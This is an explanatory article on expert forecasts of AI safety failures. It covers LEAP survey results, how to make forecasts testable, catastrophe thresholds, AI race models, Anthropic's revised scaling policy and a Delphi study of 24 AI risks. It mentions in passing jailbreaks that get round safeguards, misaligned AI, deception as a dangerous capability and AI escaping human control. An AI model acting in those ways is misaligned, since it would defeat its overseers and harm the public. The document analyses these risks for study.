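# Expert forecasts of safety failures in AI development, and how they can be tested

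## What is a forecast of an AI safety failure?

A forecast of an AI safety failure is a stated probability that an AI system will cause harm of a certain kind and size by a certain date. AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and generalists with good records in forecasting contests make such forecasts, mostly in answer to surveys. The term "safety failure" covers harm from an AI system's errors, from behaviour its makers did not intend, and from inadequate protection against misuse. Small failures already happen often enough to be counted, but the forecasts mostly concern large ones, which have happened rarely or never.

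Much of the recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that they set it up because public argument about AI is full of bold claims and counterclaims but seldom produces a forecast precise enough to turn out false.

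### Cutting corners, honest mistakes and misuse

Many of these forecasts depend on how careful developers are. Developers cut corners when they develop or release an AI system with less testing, safeguarding or oversight than they could have applied, to save time or money. For example, a company cuts corners if it plans six weeks of safety tests but stops after three because a rival has announced a launch date. If it runs all six weeks, along with every other test its engineers know of, and still misses a flaw, it has made an honest mistake, though the harm to the public may be the same.

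Deliberate misuse by outsiders, such as a criminal's use of a model to write malware, is hard to separate from a developer's own safety failure when the developer could have made the misuse harder. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026), from the US AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's own teams, the US government and outside testers attacked the model's safeguards against misuse for thousands of hours before launch. It adds that Anthropic suspects no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting round such safeguards. If that is right, a successful jailbreak does not show that Anthropic skimped on safety. One would also have to know which further safeguard the company could have added, and why it did not. Anthropic is an interested party, but so is almost everyone in a position to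 know, since most evidence of what a developer could have done is held inside the company.

Lists of AI risks sometimes mix causes with harms. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which divides risks into misuse, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as mass job losses. Corner-cutting makes misuse and malfunctions more likely, but it is not one of these categories. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came close to listing it separately. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release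 unsafe and error-prone systems. Another was deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. A race could lead to a release that makes such an attack possible, so the same disaster could belong under both headings, and adding up the probabilities for the 24 risks would count it twice.

### From a warning to a forecast

Suppose a critic warns that AI companies are rushing their models out and that it will end badly. The critic may well be right, but no later event could show the warning to be wrong, because it doesn't specify how bad the outcome will be or when it will happen.

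A forecasting question can include some specifics and still be incomplete. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) gave an event, a rough size and a ten-year horizon, but it did not specify when AI would count as the cause of the deaths or who would decide. Its only background was a link to a 2023 CNN story about chief executives' warnings. One commenter proposed asking instead what percentage of countries would adopt AI regulations to prevent such events, which is a different question, though far easier to check.

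A testable forecast needs an event, a threshold, a date, a probability and a rule for resolution (deciding whether the event happened). For the critic's warning, the event might be "an AI system causes a disaster". "Causes" needs a definition, since a disaster may result partly from an AI system's bad advice and partly from the actions of the engineer who received it. It could mean that an official investigation names the system as a main cause. The threshold could be 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a summary of LEAP's ninth survey. The date could be the end of 2035. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, also call for exact units and a time zone.

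The rushing is the hardest part, because nobody can observe haste directly. A question writer could require a finding that the developer skipped or shortened a safety test called for by its own published policy. This is a poor proxy, partly because it misses undocumented corner-cutting and partly because a developer with a lax policy can hardly ever fail it. Someone must also rule on the outcome, and inquiries into disasters can take years, so the rule should allow time for findings and name a fallback in case there is no inquiry. Even a respected source carries some risk. As *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out, an organisation can change its methods or leadership before the resolution date, and its reports may then no longer measure what the asker wanted to know.

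With an invented probability, the result might read:

> There is a 4% probability that, before 1 January 2036 (UTC), an event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage in 2026 US dollars, and that by 31 December 2038 an official investigation finds that an AI system was a main cause and that its developer had skipped or shortened a safety test required by its own published policy. If there is no official investigation, a majority of three named accident investigators can make these findings instead, by the same deadline.

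Metaculus recommends checking questions with the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria came true. The forecast above nearly passes, though people could still disagree about what counts as the "main cause". Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on the test, because nobody has said how to tell one goal from another. It suggests replacing such a question with several narrower ones.

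Making the claim precise has narrowed it considerably. The critic could accept the 4% and still think a disaster likely, because the figure covers only disasters that involve a documented lapse. The probability of any AI disaster of that size must be at least as high. If the critic puts that broader probability at 20%, then the critic expects about one in five such disasters to involve a documented lapse. A single outcome can't prove a 4% forecast right or wrong, so scoring rules, the formulas that grade probabilities against outcomes, are more informative over many forecasts than over one.

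### How large is a catastrophe?

The word "catastrophe" has no agreed size. Four thresholds recur in forecasts about AI, and they lie very far apart.

| Threshold | Who has used it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | To the end of 2050 |
| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
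| Deaths, within five years, of over a tenth of the world's population as it stood at the outset | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Human extinction, or permanent loss of human control | The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), for extinction | This century |

The top two rows have the same monetary threshold, but their death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000 (one million versus fifty). A cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would meet the monetary threshold in both rows. For scale, the Forecasting Research Institute cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime reported by the FBI for all of 2025. An accident that killed 60 people would be a major harm event in LEAP but only "substantial" on the physical-harm scale of Saeri and colleagues, two levels below "catastrophic".

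The Delphi study's threshold also covers intangible harms, such as global democratic collapse and authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in may be closer in gravity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that their experts may have pictured different routes to the same threshold. A probability of "catastrophe" from this study therefore combines judgements about deaths, money and political collapse in unknown proportions.

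Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people at today's population. LEAP's threshold counts deaths over five years, so a long famine could qualify as well as a sudden event. Extinction and permanent loss of control are separate outcomes. Everyone might survive a loss of control, and definitions vary in how many people it must affect and how hard it must be to reverse. No observer can confirm on any given date that a loss of control is permanent, so some question writers have used measurable collapse instead, such as a world population that stays below one million. That measure leaves out a future in which billions of people live under AI systems they cannot overrule.

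A forecaster contradicts themselves if, for the same cause and dates, they give a larger death toll a higher probability than a smaller one, because any disaster that kills a million people also kills at least fifty. This check doesn't apply across surveys with different dates, causes and kinds of harm.

### Whose probability, and which kind?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a research workshop, describes expert elicitation as formal methods for obtaining experts' judgements and combining them into probabilities. An expert here is someone who knows the subject but may have no record as a forecaster. Of the 339 experts who answered at least one of LEAP's first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 76 came from the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 were policy specialists.

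Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy. Most of the 60 in LEAP's early surveys qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest qualified by doing well on a public forecasting site. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought that some superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain estimates, but doubted whether they could do so in a field as technical and new as AI risk.

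Surveys then reduce many answers to one. The median is the middle answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. Suppose five experts put the probability of some disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is about 11%. Both are valid summaries. The median shows the middle of the group's views, while the mean also reflects how alarmed the most alarmed expert is. LEAP mostly reports medians and Saeri and colleagues report means, so part of any gap between their figures may come from this difference in method. "The median expert" is whoever gave the middle answer, which can be a different person for each question.

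Some percentages in these surveys are forecast quantities rather than probabilities. For example, Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. Each expert gave a value that they thought the outcome was equally likely to be above or below, and 18% is the median of those values.

An unconditional forecast is the probability of an event, whatever else happens. A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens first. LEAP often uses three scenarios for progress in AI by 2030, and in an early survey the average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. Take a disaster with invented probabilities of 1% under slow progress, 2% under moderate and 10% under rapid. The unconditional probability is the weighted sum:

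0.28 × 1% + 0.49 × 2% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 3.6%

Quoting the 10% without its condition nearly triples the forecast. A conditional forecast can also mislead about causes. Developers who skip tests may be more likely to have disasters partly because they are careless in other ways, which a law requiring the tests would not fix.

Forecasters often begin from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in comparable past cases. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomised trial of a one-hour training module that included this "outside view". But new technology can lead to events with no precedent. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to limit the launch of its model GPT-5.6. This was the government's first such request to an American AI company before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration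 asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The base rate until then was zero, so a forecaster who relied on it alone would have given the request almost no chance.

### The directive that did not count

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, a closely related question about when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

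Anthropic released Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June (date inferred from Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to switch the models off for all customers. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

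The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this order did not count, although most people would call it a government restricting an AI model. The question concerned the models' release, and they had already been out for three days. Even if the order had come earlier, people might have argued over the words "on safety grounds", because the government cited national security and, according to Anthropic, its letter gave no details of the concern.

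In the GPT-5.6 case, by contrast, the government acted before the release, but with a request, not an order. OpenAI complied with a limited preview on 26 June, and the administration cleared a broad launch in early July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, given what had just happened to Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch the case to see whether it met the criteria.

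Other questions classify the same events differently. Manifold's prediction market question *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model* covers both released and unreleased models but requires a legal obligation. An order like the one of 12 June would count if it went to OpenAI, but a request probably would not. The market's 40% for the period before 2027 and LEAP's 50% by 2030 therefore refer to different events as well as different periods.

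There is a good case for LEAP's narrow wording. Panel members who expected a restriction to come late had argued that governments usually regulate the use of a product rather than its publication, and an order issued after release fits that reasoning fairly well. Under a looser question, their forecasts would have been scored as wrong. But under the narrow wording, forecasters who foresaw an early and forceful intervention get no credit for it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a portfolio of questions with offsetting strengths, some easy to resolve and others closer to what policymakers need to know. A second LEAP question, on the withdrawal of a model already in use, would have resolved "yes" within days.

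## Why do experts expect developers to cut corners on safety?

The usual argument is that safety work takes time, and a developer that takes longer than its rivals may lose customers, investors and staff to them. A developer that comes first keeps most of the gains, but everyone bears the harm if its system fails. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, quotes the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, who called corner-cutting "an act of selfishness" for this reason. But a developer may also hurry for unselfish reasons, because it distrusts its rivals and thinks the world would be worse off if they came first.

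### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

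A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68% and its expected payoff to 0.68 × 0.8 ≈ 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut safety too. Once both reach *s* = 0.5, where each has an expected payoff of 0.25, neither gains by cutting further. A cut to 0.4 would raise a team's chance of winning to about 60% but lower its expected payoff to 0.24, because the extra disasters would outweigh the extra wins. Both teams choosing *s* = 0.5 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither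 can gain by changing its choice alone. The risk of disaster is then 50%, and both teams are worse off than if they had stayed at total safety.

With *n* teams, the equilibrium safety level is *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher *µ* means more, because talent then counts for more than haste. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At *µ* = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

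| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams can become less careful when they know more about each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so it takes little care when a rival is close behind. If the top two capabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 and *e* is 1, the winner's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. This complicates policy, because published tests of a model's abilities inform rivals as well as the public.

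These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumptions that each unit of safety reduces progress by exactly one unit and that the race has a single winner and a single prize. The direction of an effect can also reverse. If *µ* is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled on safety.

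### Firms with budgets

Economists have since replaced the abstract teams with firms. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms see enormous value in being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. It also assumes that unsafe AGI might end in "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm, whichever one caused it. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

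The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe in any case, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can, even if their warnings are sincere.

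Extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. With few firms, more money or computing power can lower the risk because each firm can then invest in both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few firms. In the model, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly also gives its rivals a reason to slow down.

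*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. The risk of disaster begins once AI capability overtakes safety research. Evenly matched firms both pause if capability is slightly ahead, but race if it is far ahead. They may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

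*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between three companies, using numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It presents these numbers as a scenario, not an estimate. Catastrophe has a 75% probability if the companies go at full speed, and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. A milder version uses 25% and 10%. In every case reported, removing the contest to be first closes most of the gap between racing and coordinating.

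These models agree partly because they all assume that safety competes with speed. They can show what follows from that assumption, but not whether it is true.

### From haste to harm

A race can lead to an accident by reducing the time developers spend on safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the probability that AGI is safe as close to zero if it is deployed immediately and approaching one as the time spent on safety research grows. In practice, much of that time goes into testing, and a short test mostly catches common failures.

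Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of every million. A test of 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of finding the fault, and a test half as long has about 5%. After release, at ten million conversations a day, the fault would appear about ten times a day. Shortening the test halves the chance of catching the fault, but the full test would probably have missed it too. This makes it hard to blame any single failure on a shortened test, even if shorter tests lead to more failures overall.

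Fast development can make testing less thorough even when no one decides to cut corners. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a three-month assessment cycle had led teams to favour frequent tests over more thorough ones, so the company lengthened the cycle to six months. A post by Anthropic (2026) on the same policy describes a related problem with biological risks. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but those results don't show that it is high either. Laboratory trials could provide more evidence, but by the time the trials finish, more powerful models are already available.

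A fault also does more damage if many people depend on the same system. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) classified the world's 100 largest listed companies by their role in AI, and found that 96 deploy it and 13 develop general-purpose models. If many of those that deploy AI rely on the same few models, a single flaw could affect a bank, a hospital and a power company on the same day, and backup systems built on the same model would have the same flaw.

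Monitoring after release can limit the damage, but it doesn't speed up a launch, so a hurried company may be tempted to delay it. Monitoring inside the company matters too, because developers use their own models to build the next ones. According to its policy, Anthropic was still planning in February 2026 to keep comprehensive logs of its critical development work and use AI to search them for problems.

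Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, gave the best-known recent warning of an accident caused by haste. The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026) reports that he finds it "very plausible" that AI will have a moment like the 1937 *Hindenburg* fire, which destroyed public confidence in airships. He described AI as promising but insufficiently tested, and the commercial pressure behind it as "unbearable". His examples, which AInauten's *Race for AI is making Hindenburg-style disaster ‘a real risk’* repeats, include a deadly software update for self-driving cars. This example illustrates a shared fault well, because one update can reach a whole fleet before anyone has seen it fail.

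Wooldridge cited how easily users can bypass chatbots' guardrails as evidence of haste. But a successful jailbreak doesn't by itself show that a developer cut corners on safety. His warning also can't be tested as a forecast, because it has no date or threshold.

### A dropped promise

The most detailed evidence about a developer's conduct comes from Anthropic, partly because it publishes so much of its reasoning. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk. From 2023, it committed the company to pause development and deployment if a model reached a new capability level before adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

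Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions resembles the reasoning in a race model. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

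The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still has an appendix on competitors, which sets out when Anthropic would delay a highly capable model. Anthropic would delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, but only for as long as it believed its lead was significant. The front-runner in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves in almost exactly this way. Anthropic would also delay if it had strong evidence that all its relevant competitors had contained catastrophic risk and it had not yet matched them.

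The episode is better evidence that developers face pressure than that they cut corners. Anthropic was preparing for a situation that, according to the policy, had not yet arisen. The company also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals' speed. It said its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for any one company to build.

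Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, add that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and that a footnote in the old policy already allowed the company to weaken them if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had thought a pause unlikely even under the old policy, but they still expect that dropping the promise to pause will make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise attracts scrutiny that a company without one avoids. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

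Other critics were much harsher. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened its promises about future models, but "quietly" is hard to defend, since the company announced the February change in a public post on the day it took effect.

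The Center for AI Safety's statement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but argues that Anthropic differs from them in the gap between its safety branding and its conduct. People could therefore sign it without believing that Anthropic tests its models less than other developers do. The signatories probably agreed on little else, since they included AI safety researchers, a co-founder of the rival company xAI, and "accelerationists" who want AI built as fast as possible (Constantin, *'Not a safe AI company'*, 2026).

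Resigning demands more of a person than signing a statement. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026 over safety concerns and joined a protest outside the company's offices on the day of the share listing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision. Both sides accept that Anthropic is competing at the front of the field, but they disagree about whether its presence there makes the other companies safer.

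### What the largest companies disclose

Evidence on other companies is more limited. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see whether they acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. None of the top 100 acknowledged "competitive dynamics", the risk from racing, although experts in the team's Delphi study had placed it among the five most severe.

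Most of those companies don't build frontier AI, so it isn't surprising that a bank, for example, doesn't mention an AI race. It is more informative that none of the 13 general-purpose developers in the top 100 mentioned racing. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination by AI, and two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of its designers or users. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the researchers drew it up in December 2025.

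Disclosure is also a poor guide to practice, because a company can manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. Anthropic discusses the race openly, but its critics still call the company unsafe. Candour may even hurt a company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash".

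### What rewards caution

The race models mostly leave out forces that discourage carelessness, some of them strong, such as liability. Suppose the winner in the two-team example with a 50% risk must pay a penalty worth half the prize if it causes a disaster. Both teams then settle at a safety level of about 0.83, and the risk falls to 17%. But the penalty has to be likely as well as large. If the courts made the winner pay in only one case out of five, the risk would still be 41%. An injured person may struggle to prove which company's model was at fault, and no company can pay out more than it owns.

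Customers can punish carelessness sooner than courts can. A hospital or bank that finds a model unreliable can switch to another, and a public failure can damage a developer's reputation with buyers who never experienced it. Some safety work also improves the product directly. John Havens of the engineering association IEEE told Conn that a developer who works through safety standards has to ask how a system will affect everyone who comes into contact with it, and ends up with a better service and more trust. Where that is true, a developer gains little by skipping the work. This resembles a higher *µ* in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. In their two-team example, both teams choose total safety if *µ* is 2 or more.

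Developers may also overestimate what they would gain by winning the race. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a coauthor, argues that the self-interested case for racing underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects the alternatives. If this is right, better-informed companies and governments would slow down out of self-interest. But a developer has to believe that slowing down is in its rivals' interest as well as its own.

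There is some evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic says that it put its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place at a reasonable cost, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to its own within months of its first. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and they say these policies provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. They also worry that the same companies will now copy Anthropic's retreat to weaker promises.

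Bueno de Mesquita argues that some AI companies ask for regulation because it also binds their rivals, which relieves the pressure to match a reckless competitor. Rules that only require disclosure can also change conduct. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them. However, emissions are easier to measure than the thoroughness of a safety test.

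These forces are strongest when failures are frequent, visible and easy to trace. A chatbot that keeps giving wrong answers loses customers within weeks. But customers cannot notice a fault that has not yet occurred, and damages for a disaster that kills millions would exceed any developer's assets. Competition is therefore likely to protect everyday reliability fairly well and to erode mainly the precautions against rare, very large disasters.

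## How much do experts think precautions would lower the risk?

Race models suggest why developers might take fewer precautions, but they don't show how much this would raise the risk. Two studies each asked one group of experts to forecast the same harm with and without extra precautions. Both groups expected the precautions to remove a large share of the risk.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for their Delphi study, which ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. To qualify, an expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. In the later rounds, the researchers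 pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so anyone who changed nothing kept their old forecast. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030, so 20 points for "catastrophic" meant a 20% probability. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

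The five levels covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
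| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigations it stayed above 10% for only five, though it was at least 5% for all 24. The results for five of the most relevant risks were:

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations | Approximate fall |
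|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or cyber-offence that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" is the closest of the 24 risks to corner-cutting, and it has the largest proportional fall of the five. One expert thought the industry could make the race less intense quite easily, for example by having developers jointly own an insurance company and police each other through it.

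The intervals are narrower than the real uncertainty. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the experts' actual answers and measuring how much the average varies. An interval of 16.9% to 26.4% therefore shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, not the range that probably contains the true probability of a catastrophe. If the whole panel shared a mistaken belief, adding similar experts would have narrowed the interval without making it more accurate. The intervals also overlap heavily, so the order of the risks in the table is uncertain.

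### What the catastrophic level counts

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it at the highest severity level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study. This affects the comparison between scenarios because a precaution that prevented a million deaths but left a $100 billion loss would not lower the probability of a "catastrophe".

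The financial threshold also caused confusion. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Even so, anonymous commenters on fraud, false information and cyberattacks took the threshold to be $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion by five years. One argues that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more damage than that, which would make a catastrophe by 2030 almost certain on this reading of the threshold.

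Most of the panel can't have read the threshold that way, or the average for weapons and cyberattacks would have been much higher than 21%. But a minority who did could have raised the average a lot. If 15% of the raters gave a probability of 100% and everyone else 7%, the average would be about 21%. The study's averages could therefore combine answers from a few people who think the catastrophe is already happening and many who think it unlikely.

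Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion, even in a future that was going well overall. Few people would call that a safety failure, and it would be hard to prevent by testing models more thoroughly. This may partly explain why the estimated risk from inequality and unemployment remained at 11% under pragmatic mitigations.

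Some precautions reduce harm, but not enough to bring it below the threshold for catastrophe. One expert compared AI-enabled cyberattacks to earthquakes, arguing that very costly attacks would continue but that societies could learn to detect them and rebuild faster. An expert who expects this should give similar probabilities of catastrophe with and without the precautions, even if they think the precautions are well worth having.

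### Why the 24 probabilities cannot be added

Eighteen risks of 10% each can't be added to get the overall risk, because the sum would be 180%. If the 18 catastrophes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 were the same catastrophe under different names, the chance would be only 10%.

The truth probably lies between these extremes, but the study can't show where because Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. They also warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated, and the categories overlap. For example, one expert called governance failure a direct cause of racing and unsafe deployment, and gave it a 40% probability of catastrophe.

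Different groups of experts also rated different risks. For example, 68 experts claimed knowledge of competitive dynamics and 125 claimed knowledge of misalignment, so comparing two rows of the table partly means comparing two groups of experts.

### Did the experts picture the same precautions?

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short. They worried that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the experts on a number whose practical meaning they didn't know. They concede that the experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

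The experts' written comments show that they had different measures in mind. One expert on misalignment thought that much of the benefit would come from slowing AI progress and forcing companies to adopt basic internal security. An expert on dangerous capabilities assumed limits on computing power and compulsory tests before release. An expert on loss of human agency instead imagined labels showing where content came from, removal of harmful material, and screens that offer users a choice. That expert estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe without these measures and 5% with them. Another expert objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear engineers don't economise on safety. The average fall in estimated risk therefore doesn't apply to any particular policy, and a government could not adopt "pragmatic mitigations" and expect the risk to halve.

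For all 24 risks, the experts expected significantly less severe harm with mitigations than without. This is good evidence that they agreed about the direction of the effect, but the survey's design may have encouraged this agreement. Someone who rates a risk under business as usual and then again with "mitigations" will feel some pressure to give a lower figure the second time. One expert noticed a typical shift of about five points in the answers on overreliance on AI, and wondered how much of it was due to a bias towards round numbers.

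Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the highest risks also fell the most. Experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or high figures may have more room to fall. Their study design can't distinguish between these explanations. The last explanation applies most to falls measured in percentage points, since a risk that starts at 9% cannot fall by 10 points.

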